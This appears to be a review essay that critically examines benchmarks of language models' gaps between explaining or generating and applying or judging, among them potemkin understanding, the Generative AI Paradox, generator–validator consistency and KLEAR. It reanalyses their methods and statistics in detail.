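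The researchers graded the definitions and the literary writing themselves because, they argue, some concepts required specialized knowledge. That is true of terms like *anacoluthon*, a sudden break in grammatical structure. But independent graders who didn't know what the study was about would have been better, because leniency toward the definitions or strictness toward the poems would have widened the gap.

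The overall editing rate of 40% mainly reflects game theory, which supplied about 80% of the data. A program could easily check game-theory answers, so the researchers collected 630 of them, compared with 84 for literary techniques and 77 for biases.

None of this explains the whole gap. After defining game-theory concepts correctly, the models still misclassified 21% of the examples. This is the most dependable result in the benchmark because the concepts are exact, economics students wrote the examples, and the prompts imposed no extra constraints. The error rate is much lower than the headline numbers, but too high to call an occasional slip.

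Another objection is that asking for one definition is too easy a test. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They estimated how often a model that passed would get ten more classifications right. The share rose from 0.19 when only the definition was required to 0.40 when four correct classifications were required as well. These estimates exclude models that did no better than chance.

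Mancoridis and colleagues consider that a modest gain, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A person who gets 5% of questions wrong would meet it only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If all concepts were equally hard, a model would need to get about 91% of questions right to reach 0.40. The longer exam is therefore a clearly better test than the definition, but most models that pass it would still get at least one of the next ten questions wrong.

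### Whether the old rates still hold

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a re-run of the benchmark on models from 2026, so its rates shouldn't be read as a description of current systems. Some indirect evidence suggests that game theory, at least, has become easier for models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on game theory, checked whether models could tell which type of game a scenario described, and frontier models were very accurate. This makes the old classifying rates doubtful for newer models, but it doesn't provide new rates, because recognizing a type of game is a different task from deciding whether a table of payoffs is an example of weak dominance.

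Individual examples of the gap continued to appear after the benchmark. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes two models that could explain how to compare decimals but didn't do it reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, got a comparison of 9.90 and 9.11 wrong when asked it as a question, then worked through it correctly when giving a lesson. Such cases show that the gap can occur even with very simple material. Measuring the gap requires a controlled test, and later attempts vary widely in how well they isolate application from other factors.

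### Tests that let the model write the exam

Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, automated the whole procedure. They took 280 concepts from the subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions. A model wrote a detailed explanation of each concept, turned it into multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and then answered the questions without seeing the explanation. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave answers that did not match their own keys. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro concluded that a significant gap exists between explaining and understanding.

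The method is easy to run and works for any topic, but it doesn't show that a model explained a concept correctly or that it then failed to apply it. Nobody checked the explanations or the answer keys for accuracy, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer because the key it had written earlier was wrong. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro accept this because they want to measure whether a model's knowledge is consistent, and a disagreement is evidence of inconsistency whichever step caused it. The test is therefore closer to a measure of consistency than of a gap between explaining and applying.

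The questions may not require applying the concept. In the one example printed in full, GPT-4o had explained graph theory, the study of networks of points and links, and was then asked to pick all the true statements about the field from a list of ten. The list included the claims that graph theory began with Leonhard Euler's work on the bridges of Königsberg and that it arose in the late twentieth century. The question can be answered from memory, without analyzing a network. GPT-4o picked all five true statements and no others.

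On questions of this kind, a model that judged each statement correctly 95% of the time would pick the exact set in only about 60% of cases. Its score could therefore be lower than its MMLU-Pro score, which the study compares it with, even if the model applied its knowledge equally well in both. The two scores had a correlation of 0.36, so one accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other.

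### Rules in one set of questions, cases in another

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare how well models know a set of rules with how well they apply them to cases. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for interpreting a person's character and fortune from their time of birth. Li and Huang treat Bazi as cultural knowledge and do not claim that its predictions come true. Six recent models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 1,454 questions about the rules and 1,038 about individual birth charts. They scored 71% to 86% on the rules but only 52% to 62% on the charts. Some models sometimes failed to give a valid answer, mostly on the chart questions, but the gaps were still 17 to 30 percentage points when those cases were excluded.

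It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from difficulty applying rules. The two sets contain different questions, and the chart questions may need more knowledge. The systems did about as well on some kinds of chart question as on the rules. They averaged 85% on "luck pillars," which concern the periods of a person's life, but only 37% on careers. A language model also wrote and verified the answer key, with no documented expert review of the full set of questions.

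A more basic problem is that Li and Huang labeled 464 of the chart questions as asking about recorded events in the life of the chart's subject. If Bazi doesn't predict real events, a model could apply every rule perfectly and still choose the wrong event. The systems did better on the chart questions that asked for an interpretation according to the rules, scoring 57% to 66%. That is still well below their scores on the rules themselves, so a gap remains without the questions about life events, but its cause is unclear.

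The other benchmark, *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026), covers the methods of famous investors. It describes each method as a series of gates, some of which end the analysis if a company fails. For example, Warren Buffett's first gate is whether he understands the business, and he has said that pharmaceutical companies are outside his competence. A model asked to judge a drug company by Buffett's method should therefore reject it immediately. If the model goes on to discuss the company's price and earnings, it hasn't followed his procedure, even if it can state all his criteria.

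Chen and Qu scored models gate by gate. The leading models in the trial scored about 0.77 when they had to reconstruct a procedure and between 0.57 and 0.62 when they had to apply one to a new scenario. A gap between explaining and applying would produce this pattern. A composite of several automatic measures hid most of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 on reconstruction by this composite, which Chen and Qu think rewards fluent prose.

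Chen and Qu's results are weak evidence about the size of the gap. They call the trial preliminary, and different judging models scored different answers. The levels also used different questions. No people took the test, and Chen and Qu based their estimate that human experts would score between 0.85 and 0.90 on other benchmarks. The more useful lesson is that a test that scores the overall quality of an answer can miss a skipped step that changes the decision.

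A test that compares only averages can also miss a gap that would show up if it compared each explanation with the action that followed. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) had models compete in a simulated Hotelling market, in which sellers choose where to position themselves. In most conditions, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 20% to 30% of cases and never carried it out. In one condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out equally often, and the study reports that the gap had closed. But the same results list a gap of 14.8% for that condition. Both can be true if the model sometimes described the right strategy and played another, and about equally often played the right strategy without having described it.

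### Holding the knowledge fixed

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled test so far, because it keeps the required knowledge the same and changes only how hard it is to apply. Kim, Kang and colleagues first examined 7,340 questions from existing Korean exams for language models and found that 61% could be answered by recalling a fact. The questions that required more application also tended to require different and more specialized knowledge, so a lower score on them could come from either missing knowledge or difficulty applying it.

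To separate having knowledge from applying it, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind an existing question and note what to exclude. GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions that relied only on that knowledge. At the easier of two levels, one rule was relevant, and the model being tested had to judge whether the case met its conditions. At the harder level, two or more rules could plausibly apply, and the model had to decide which one governed the case.

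When GPT-5.5 had only a loose instruction to keep to the same knowledge, 20.4% of its questions required outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% when it had the written list. After automatic checks and a review by Korean-speaking annotators, 287 of 1,964 candidate questions remained.

Thirty of the original questions had new versions at both levels, so the two levels can be compared directly. Seven of the eight models did worse at the harder level, and the eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 93.3% at both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7% and Qwen3.5 from 76.7% to 58.3%. The sample is small, and a drop of 12 points amounts to three or four of the 30 sets of questions. Still, this pattern across the eight models would be unlikely if the levels were equally difficult.

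The absolute scores are hard to interpret because of how Kim and colleagues selected the questions. They started from questions that at least two of three Korean models had got wrong, and kept only new versions that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, also got wrong. The scores therefore measure performance on unusually difficult questions, and we can't infer much from them about how often models misapply what they know in ordinary use. However, the same filter applied at both levels, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

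KLEAR didn't require the models to explain anything, so it's unclear whether a model that chose the wrong rule could have stated the right one. Kim and colleagues addressed this by putting three of the relevant facts into the prompt. This fixed most of the mistakes at the easier level, where seven of the eight models then answered between 83% and 100% of the questions correctly. Many of their earlier errors had therefore come from not knowing or not recalling the facts.

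The reminder helped less when rules competed. With the facts supplied, accuracy at that level ranged from 63% to 94%. Kim and colleagues then added statements about how the facts were related, such as which rule was the principle and which the exception. This raised the scores of all eight models by 3 to 15 points. The models already had the rules, so some of their earlier errors came from not knowing which rule took precedence.

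## Producing good work and failing questions about it

Research on the generation–understanding gap starts from something a model can make, such as a summary, a story or a picture, whereas tests of explaining and applying start from a concept the model is supposed to have. The best-known statement of the gap is *The Generative AI Paradox*, which Peter West and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They argued that people nearly always have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. Most people who can write a good summary can also recognize one, and many others can recognize one but not write it. West and colleagues suspected that language models and image generators differ from people in this respect, since developers train them directly to reproduce expert work.

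The hypothesis compares two scores on a task t. The generation score g measures how well a person or a model produces the work. The understanding score u measures how well they select such work or answer questions about it. In symbols:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

The hypothesis is that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will score higher on understanding by more than a margin ε. This margin must be reasonably large, but the paper doesn't give a number for it. Suppose a model writes acceptable summaries 90% of the time and picks the right summary from a list 75% of the time. The hypothesis predicts that a person who writes acceptable summaries just as often would pick the right one much more than 75% of the time.

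This hypothesis compares models with people. A model can be better at picking summaries than at writing them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as a person with the same writing score would be even better at picking.

It is hard to find a person whose writing score exactly matches a model's, so the researchers used a looser test. They counted a dataset as support if people wrote no better than the model but selected better. They assumed that people who wrote as well as the model would select even better.

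### Selecting answers and answering questions

Selective evaluation gives a model the same task in two forms. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way on 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarizing, common sense and logical inference. For example, on XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, the model wrote its own summary of an article and, separately, picked the right summary from a set of candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether the written answers were acceptable.

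Interrogative evaluation tests models with questions about generated work. For example, a model might write a news article to fit a given summary. If workers approved the article, the model was then shown it and asked to choose the summary that fit it best. For images, the researchers had the image generator Midjourney make pictures from 100 prompts, then asked other systems 1,871 questions about what the pictures showed.

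The results, now three years old, mostly supported the hypothesis. On 10 of the 13 language datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating but trailed them at selecting, and both models did so on 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also made frequent mistakes when answering questions about texts they had written, and people did better on the same questions. On the questions about pictures, people scored 96% to 98%. The best of the smaller image-reading models, from the BLIP-2 family, scored 85% to 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard scored 56% to 74%.

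Some models did much worse at picking the right answer when the wrong options were harder to rule out. On XSUM, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were easy to dismiss and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, fell from 100% to about 69%. People scored high in both cases.

### Whose writing counted as human

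For the human generation score on the language tests, West and colleagues had workers rate the correctness of the reference answers that came with each dataset, rather than asking people to write new ones. Some of these references are very short. In one item, the question is why Austin goes to a bar and has a drink after a rough day at work. The dataset's answer was "Settle down", while the model's was two long sentences about stress, relief and company.

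A model can beat the human-written references in XSUM without beating a competent human writer, because XSUM is a particularly poor source of human summaries. Its references are the sentences with which BBC journalists introduced their articles. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that these introductions often contain true information that the rest of the article lacks. One reference, for example, mentions the 2016 London mayoral election, but its article never gives the year. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), people rated whether summaries were faithful to their articles. The XSUM references averaged 0.37 out of 1, and the best OpenAI model in the study averaged 0.97. Zhang and colleagues also hired freelance writers to summarize news articles, and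 raters found the freelancers' summaries about as good as that model's.

The same references also served as the answer key for the selection task. Workers would tend to rate a poor reference as incorrect and would also be less likely to pick it from the list, which lowers both human scores. A model's generation score depends on its own answers, so a poor reference can lower only its selection score. West and colleagues found that generation and selection scores rose and fell together across datasets more closely for people than for GPT-4, and took this as further support. The shared references may explain at least part of that difference.

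The people who did the selecting were also an unusually good team. The researchers recruited the 130 workers who did best in a qualifying round and, for the language tasks, reported the majority vote of three workers on each question. If each worker gets 90% of yes/no questions right and their mistakes are independent, the majority gets

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

of them right. The hypothesis is about one person who can both write and select. The experiment compared a model with dataset writers on one task and with a committee of screened workers on the other.

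The interrogative test of language is more direct, because people and models answered the same questions about the same text. But it shows only that people understood the models' writing better than the models did. The hypothesis also requires that people understand their own writing, which the researchers assumed. This is plausible for short texts that the writer can reread, but human scores can depend heavily on whether rereading is allowed. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined an earlier comparison in which people had understood short English statements better than models. When people could no longer reread a statement after seeing the question, their scores dropped significantly, and the model Falcon-180B-Chat outperformed them.

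GPT-4's mistake about the three friends who build a house is also debatable. The question was how many times one of them, Bob, had sketched the house. The only relevant details in the story are that the friends spent years sketching designs together and that Bob, the architect, drew one. The researchers also marked GPT-4 wrong for saying that the plumbing probably came after the walls, because real builders put pipes in first. But the story mentions the walls before the plumbing, so GPT-4's reading is reasonable. The researchers chose these examples because they considered the answers wrong, so the examples don't show how often GPT-4 misread its own stories.

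### How the researchers built the hard options

For the easy wrong options on XSUM, the researchers used the summary of a different article. For the hard ones, they replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others of the same type, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. To answer correctly, GPT-4 had to choose a journalist's introduction, which might contain facts missing from the article, over a summary it had written itself.

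Guessing would score 50% with two options and 20% with five, so a score of 19% suggests that something, possibly style, drew GPT-4 toward the wrong answer. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by human writers and by models about equally, but models acting as judges consistently preferred the stories by models, even without being told who had written them. This makes style a plausible explanation for GPT-4's score but doesn't establish it, because the study tested stories and GPT-4 was judging summaries.

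Style probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 also wrote the hard options for FaithDial, a set of document-based conversations, and it did much better there. West and colleagues noticed that models made most of their selection mistakes when the texts were long. People could still find the right XSUM summary among the same options, so GPT-4 failed at something people could do. But the 19% doesn't measure the share of news summaries that GPT-4 understood.

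### Two systems for one picture

In the image tests, Midjourney generated all the images, while OpenCLIP and a related model, CLIP, neither of which can generate images, did the selecting. A difference between Midjourney and OpenCLIP may be evidence about the state of the technology, but it can't show that one model fails to understand what it produces.

The scores don't show drawing to be the stronger ability either. This table gives the results on four sets of prompts, using the best CLIP or OpenCLIP version for each:

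| Prompts | Midjourney draws a match | Best model picks the match | People pick the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| PaintSkill | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| T2ICompBench | 71% | 88% | 97% |
| DrawBench | 63% | 85% | 100% |

On all four sets, the selecting model did better than Midjourney. The results support the hypothesis only under West and colleagues' assumption that an average person would draw worse than Midjourney. That assumption is easy to believe for artistic style, but the scores in the table measure whether a picture matches its description.

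Midjourney's scores are also generous. It draws four pictures for each prompt, and the researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of them succeeded, reasoning that a user would pick the best one. If each picture had the same independent chance of success, an 85% success rate per prompt would require only about 38% per picture, since 1 − 0.62⁴ ≈ 0.85. Pictures drawn from one prompt probably succeed or fail together to some extent, so the real figure should be higher than 38%. Even so, this scoring relies on a person to select the best picture, an ability that the other half of the test measures.

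The selection scores in the last two columns average easy and hard pairs, so they depend on the mix. The gap would disappear with only easy pairs, on which the people and nearly all the models scored 100%, and would be about twice as large with only hard pairs. The researchers also kept only the pairs on which three workers agreed, which removes pictures that confuse people but not pictures that confuse models. OpenCLIP's 69% on hard pairs is still weak, since its error rate is 0.62 after correcting for guessing between two pictures.

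### Tests on newer models

Later researchers have mostly tested parts of the hypothesis instead of repeating the comparison on 13 datasets. In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) used computer programs, whose output can be checked by running them. They collected problems for which every model in the study had written a program that passed all the tests. Each model then had to predict its own program's output for each test input without running the program. On 152 fairly simple problems, the models correctly predicted every output for 55% to 97% of their own programs. On 328 harder problems, the range was 42% to 64%.

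This comparison is cleaner than most because the same model did both tasks and the programs it wrote passed the tests. The scoring is strict, though. The harder problems had about 15 tests each, and a model failed the whole program if it got one prediction wrong. If all predictions were independent and equally difficult, a model would need to get about 97% of them right to score 64%. Mistakes probably cluster within programs, so the true accuracy per prediction is likely to be lower. Gao and colleagues didn't test programmers, who may also lose track of a long calculation they would normally leave to the computer.

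The models predicted the output of their own programs more accurately than the output of other models' programs that solved the same problems. For the simpler problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86% on its own solutions and 49% on those by OpenAI's o1 at its low reasoning setting.

Other researchers have avoided the problem of separate systems by testing unified multimodal models, which both write text and draw pictures. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous movie posters from memory and, in separate requests, to describe them. They checked both against a list of requirements for each poster. The pictures failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions 45%. On the poster for the second Harry Potter movie, Harry holds a sword, but the description gave him a wand and added the house-elf Dobby in the background.

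The 45% figure is probably too high. When the researchers found an invented character or object in a first round of checking, they added a requirement that it be absent. All the serious inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions had already failed these added requirements. This doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because smaller errors, such as the wand, were also about five times as common in the descriptions.

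Aerni and colleagues found a similar gap in a controlled experiment. They trained two smaller models to draw 600 portraits of invented people from their names. Both learned to draw the right eye color, hair and accessories, but they did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about those features.

In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended this to 350 invented facts, such as the number on a fictional character's jersey. The training pictures showed each fact, but the captions never mentioned it. After training, the model SenseNova-U1 drew 61% of the facts correctly but gave the right answer in words for only 20%, where guessing would have scored 16%. It drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but couldn't state any of them.

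These experiments show a gap within one model, but not quite the gap that West and colleagues described. In their interrogative test, the model could see the text it had generated, whereas here it had to answer without seeing its picture, so it may have failed to recall what it drew. A model that can't say which number belongs on a jersey might read it correctly from its own drawing. These experiments also lack the human comparison that the hypothesis requires.

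### Gaps that run the other way

West and colleagues also found a reversed gap, in which GPT-4 was often better at checking text than at writing it. They asked GPT-4 for text under exact constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft," seventh word "beach" and tenth word "math." Then they asked it whether the text met the constraints. They suggested that precise constraints are easy to check but leave little freedom in writing.

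The same reasoning helps explain the original gap. A story about building a house can go in thousands of acceptable directions, so the writer can avoid anything difficult, while a question about the story usually has one right answer. When a sentence must meet exact constraints, nearly every attempt fails, but checking one takes only some counting. So which task is harder depends partly on how many answers the tester would accept. Much other research on language models assumes that checking is the easier task. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies how models produce and verify facts, notes that the paradox reverses this usual gap but concerns different kinds of task and need not have the same cause.

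Models that produce both text and images can be better at either one, depending on the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. For example, the model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or draw him. On questions about world knowledge, an open model called Bagel got 88% right in words and 59% in pictures. On instructions to edit an image, it was better at making the edit (76%) than at describing the result (59%).

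When a model fails to draw the right answer, poor drawing ability alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models answer ordinary text questions with an image containing the written answer. The models did well when they answered in text, and also in a control task where they were given the answer and only had to render it. Their performance collapsed when they had to work out the answer and render it in one step. Skill at rendering was almost unrelated to success on this combined task.

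*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on rules invented for each task. One prompt might define a plain blue square as an instruction to remove an object, and another might make an object's weight depend on its color. The best of the 12 models, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 57 out of 100 overall. The researchers then turned the drawing tasks into multiple-choice questions about what the finished picture should look like. Models often chose the right description of a picture they had failed to draw, which the researchers call "know-but-cannot-draw."

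The paper's abstract attributes the failures to poor comprehension of the prompt, but its analysis of the multiple-choice results attributes them to poor execution. Both probably contribute. The multiple-choice questions showed the model the correct description alongside three wrong ones, and recognizing it is easier than working it out from the rules. Scores rose substantially when the researchers added expert-written hints to the drawing prompts. The hints would have helped much less if the models had already worked out what to draw. But Nano Banana Pro gained much more from them than Bagel did, which suggests that Bagel also had trouble drawing what the hints described.

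## Rejecting one's own answer

ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then called 7 + 8 = 15 false. Li and colleagues call this a lack of generator–validator consistency. The generator prompt asks the model for an answer, and the validator prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is correct. Consistency is the percentage of cases in which the model's verdict agrees with its having given the answer.

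If this test were scored by how often a model approves its own answers, a model that labeled every answer "correct" would score 100% without checking any of them. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways, depending on the task.

For arithmetic, the model writes one correct answer and one deliberately incorrect answer, and then judges them. One question in the paper is 89,541 − 9,374. The model wrote 80,167 as its correct answer and 98,815 as its incorrect one, which leaves four possible results:

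| Answer | What the model was trying to write | Verdict "True" | Verdict "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,167 | A correct answer | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| 98,815 | An incorrect answer | Inconsistent | Consistent |

A model that always answered "True" would be consistent on the first answer and inconsistent on the second, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing. The answer 80,167 is correct, but the scoring doesn't depend on that.

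For trivia, the model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, then chooses between them when they are shown in random order. For example, when asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, it wrote "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as the misleading one. Always picking option A would again score 50%. Choosing between two answers is probably easier than judging one on its own, because the model only has to prefer its answer to a decoy it wrote.

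Li and colleagues ran their tests in June 2023. The table gives consistency in percent for three of their four models:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 95.3 | 89.6 | 79.9 |
| Writing style | 94.3 | 92.6 | 74.6 |
| Arithmetic | 75.6 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Changing a sum | 62.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Keeping to a persona | 52.0 | 79.6 | 49.0 |
| Average | 75.8 | 79.1 | 59.9 |

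Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, giving harmless replies to harmful questions, on which it scored 51.6%. The researchers left the GPT models out of that task because those models gave the same stock reply every time.

Consistency varied widely by task. GPT-4 was almost always consistent on trivia but barely better than chance at keeping to a persona. In the persona task, a model has to write from a given point of view even when the assignment conflicts with it. In the paper's example, a model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, and then judged that a supporter of the Second Amendment was the more likely author. The model had failed to stay in character, but its judgment of the text was sensible. Without this task, GPT-4 would have averaged about 82% and GPT-3.5 about 79%.

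These models are more than three years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues later raised Alpaca's score by training it on its own consistent answers. On trivia, the answers a model confirmed were about 10% more accurate than those it contradicted. Agreement was therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but not strong evidence, which is useful to know when reading later results.

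### Answers a model accepts but doesn't give

Li and colleagues' test covers only answers that the model writes. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a consistent model should also agree with itself about answers it could have given. They found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, answered "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of." If the model had written "dog" and then approved it, a test that asked only about the written answer would have missed this inconsistency. Conversely, "fruit" was the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of," but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

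*The Future of Facts* shows more clearly what the yes/no test can miss. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on the same facts with new answers. Afterward, the models gave only the new answers, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old ones. Each model would therefore pass a test of whether it accepts its own answers, even though it also accepts answers incompatible with them.

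To include such cases, Rodriguez and colleagues compare two scores for every candidate answer. The validator score is

l_V = log [P(yes) / P(no)],

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two verdicts. The generator score is

l_G = log [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability of the answer's first token. Both scores are log-odds, which are 0 at even odds and rise as the model becomes more confident. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores over all the candidates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

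Probabilities also preserve information that a one-word verdict loses. A model that gives "True" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% would both answer "True." *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore measures a model's confidence in its own answer as P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)], which would be 0.51 for the first model and 0.99 for the second.

For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 on questions about categories, like the poodle one. Much of this arose because both scores tended to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers alone. On trivia questions, where all the candidate answers were right, it was only 0.19.

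A low correlation among right answers isn't necessarily a fault, though. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, by three of the four *RankAlign* researchers, makes this point. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will say "heart attack" far more often because most people do. The original measure counts this difference as inconsistency.

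Their solution is to compare how likely a model is to give an answer when it is asked for a correct one, p_G, with how likely it is to give the same answer when asked for an incorrect one, p_G′. The corrected score is

s = log p_G − log p_G′.

Suppose that when a model is asked for a noble gas, it says "helium" 30% of the time and "oganesson," a very rare synthetic element, 0.03% of the time. When asked for something that isn't a noble gas, it gives those answers 0.3% and 0.0003% of the time. Each name is 100 times as likely when the model is asked for a noble gas, so both get the same corrected score even though the model says "helium" far more often. The researchers prove that for an ideally rational speaker, this score differs from the validator's log-odds by a single term. They can't measure that term, so they assume it is close to zero.

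For Gemma-2-9b, the correction raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48 when the task was naming members of a category, and from 0.16 to 0.25 on instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. A simpler version, which subtracts the answer's log probability when no question is given, raised the two correlations to 0.50 and 0.44. On programming problems, where the researchers used a larger model, the simpler version lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, despite the paper's statement that both corrections help on every task. Rare wording therefore explains some of the apparent gap, but even the corrected correlations are far from perfect.

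### Judging one's own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it might be applying a consistent but mistaken idea, as Ana did with her 5-8-5 haikus, or no consistent idea. Mancoridis and colleagues used self-grading to distinguish these explanations for the failures in their define-and-use benchmark. They had nine models each write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, 2,880 texts in all. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own text was an example. The incoherence score is the share of verdicts that didn't match what the model had been asked to write, doubled so that guessing scores 1.

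The score averaged 0.22, which means that 11% of the verdicts didn't match. GPT-4o, which scored 0.64, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.61, account for most of the mismatches. The other seven models scored between 0.03 and 0.19 and averaged 0.11, or about one mismatch in every 18 verdicts.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to Ana's case. It never contradicted itself about its own examples of psychological biases, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on about 41% of their labels for Reddit posts, even though it had defined the biases correctly. It may have had a coherent idea of each bias that differed from theirs. But the Reddit posts were often ambiguous, and a model that writes its own examples can choose obvious ones. The seven models in the main benchmark misjudged about 13% of their own texts and 27.5% of the examples with human labels. Here too, many of their mistakes may have been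 coherent misconceptions, or their own texts may just have been easier to judge.

A mismatch can also occur by chance, because a model may judge the same text differently in different runs. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) measured this variation by asking models the same questions repeatedly. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of the questions. On average, they took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means they never changed. The method mostly detects obvious contradictions, and the questions weren't about the 32 concepts. Still, variation this small would be unlikely to produce a mismatch rate like GPT-4o's 32%.

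### What the lower bound covers

The second self-grading test by Mancoridis and colleagues runs automatically and can cover any subject. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It grades its answers in separate queries. To catch a grader that approves everything, the researchers also have the model put a subtle error into each answer, and the grader should reject the altered version.

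On average, 31% of the verdicts differed from the expected ones. The paper doubles this to 62% and presents it as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. It argues that when a model rejects its own answer, it has made a mistake about the concept in either the answer or the rejection. When a model approves its own wrong answer, the test misses both mistakes, so the real number of failures can only be higher.

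When a model rejects its own answer, the mistake may be in the answer or in the grading, and the test counts both cases the same way. In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question about two people at a family reunion. One person's father had a grandfather whose brother was the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model answered that the two were third cousins, then graded this answer as incorrect. The answer was right, so the mistake was in the grading. The two people's great-grandfathers were brothers, so they share great-great-grandparents, which makes them third cousins.

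Suppose a model answers 100 questions and rejects 31 of its answers. At least 31 pairs of an answer and a verdict must then contain a mistake. But the 100 answers could all be right, with the model making 31 mistakes in grading. Its error rate across the 200 answering and grading tasks could therefore be as low as 15.5%. The test sets a lower bound on the share of pairs that contain a mistake, whereas the potemkin rate in the main benchmark is the share of questions that a model gets wrong.

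The doubled figure isn't a lower bound on either. Thirty-one disagreements prove at least 31 mistakes, not 62. Doubling makes sense as a correction for guessing, but it depends on an assumption about how the mistakes arose, and a lower bound has to hold however they arose. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves both self-grading scores, to 0.11 for incoherence and 0.31 for the lower bound. Halving is right here because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled both scores.

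Even the 31% depends on every question having one definite answer. The models wrote the questions, and some questions may have been vague enough to have two defensible answers, in which case the answers could disagree without either being wrong. The grading prompt also required the model to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct," including the reasoning, so a small flaw in an explanation could lead the model to reject a correct answer.

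The score also counts both rejections of the model's real answers and approvals of the altered ones. A grader that approved everything would be wrong on half the items without ever rejecting its own answer. The mismatch rate was 43% for Gemini 2.0 and 41% for both Llama 3.3 and Qwen2-VL, which is close to what a grader would get by approving or rejecting nearly everything. So these rates don't show that the models rejected about 40% of their own answers.

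The two self-grading tests rank the same models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst incoherence scores, 0.61, but the best score on the automatic test, 0.36. Gemini 2.0 had a low incoherence score, 0.09, but the worst score on the automatic test, 0.86. Across the nine models, the correlation between the published scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but if both tests measured a general tendency toward self-contradiction, a model that did badly on one should usually do badly on the other.

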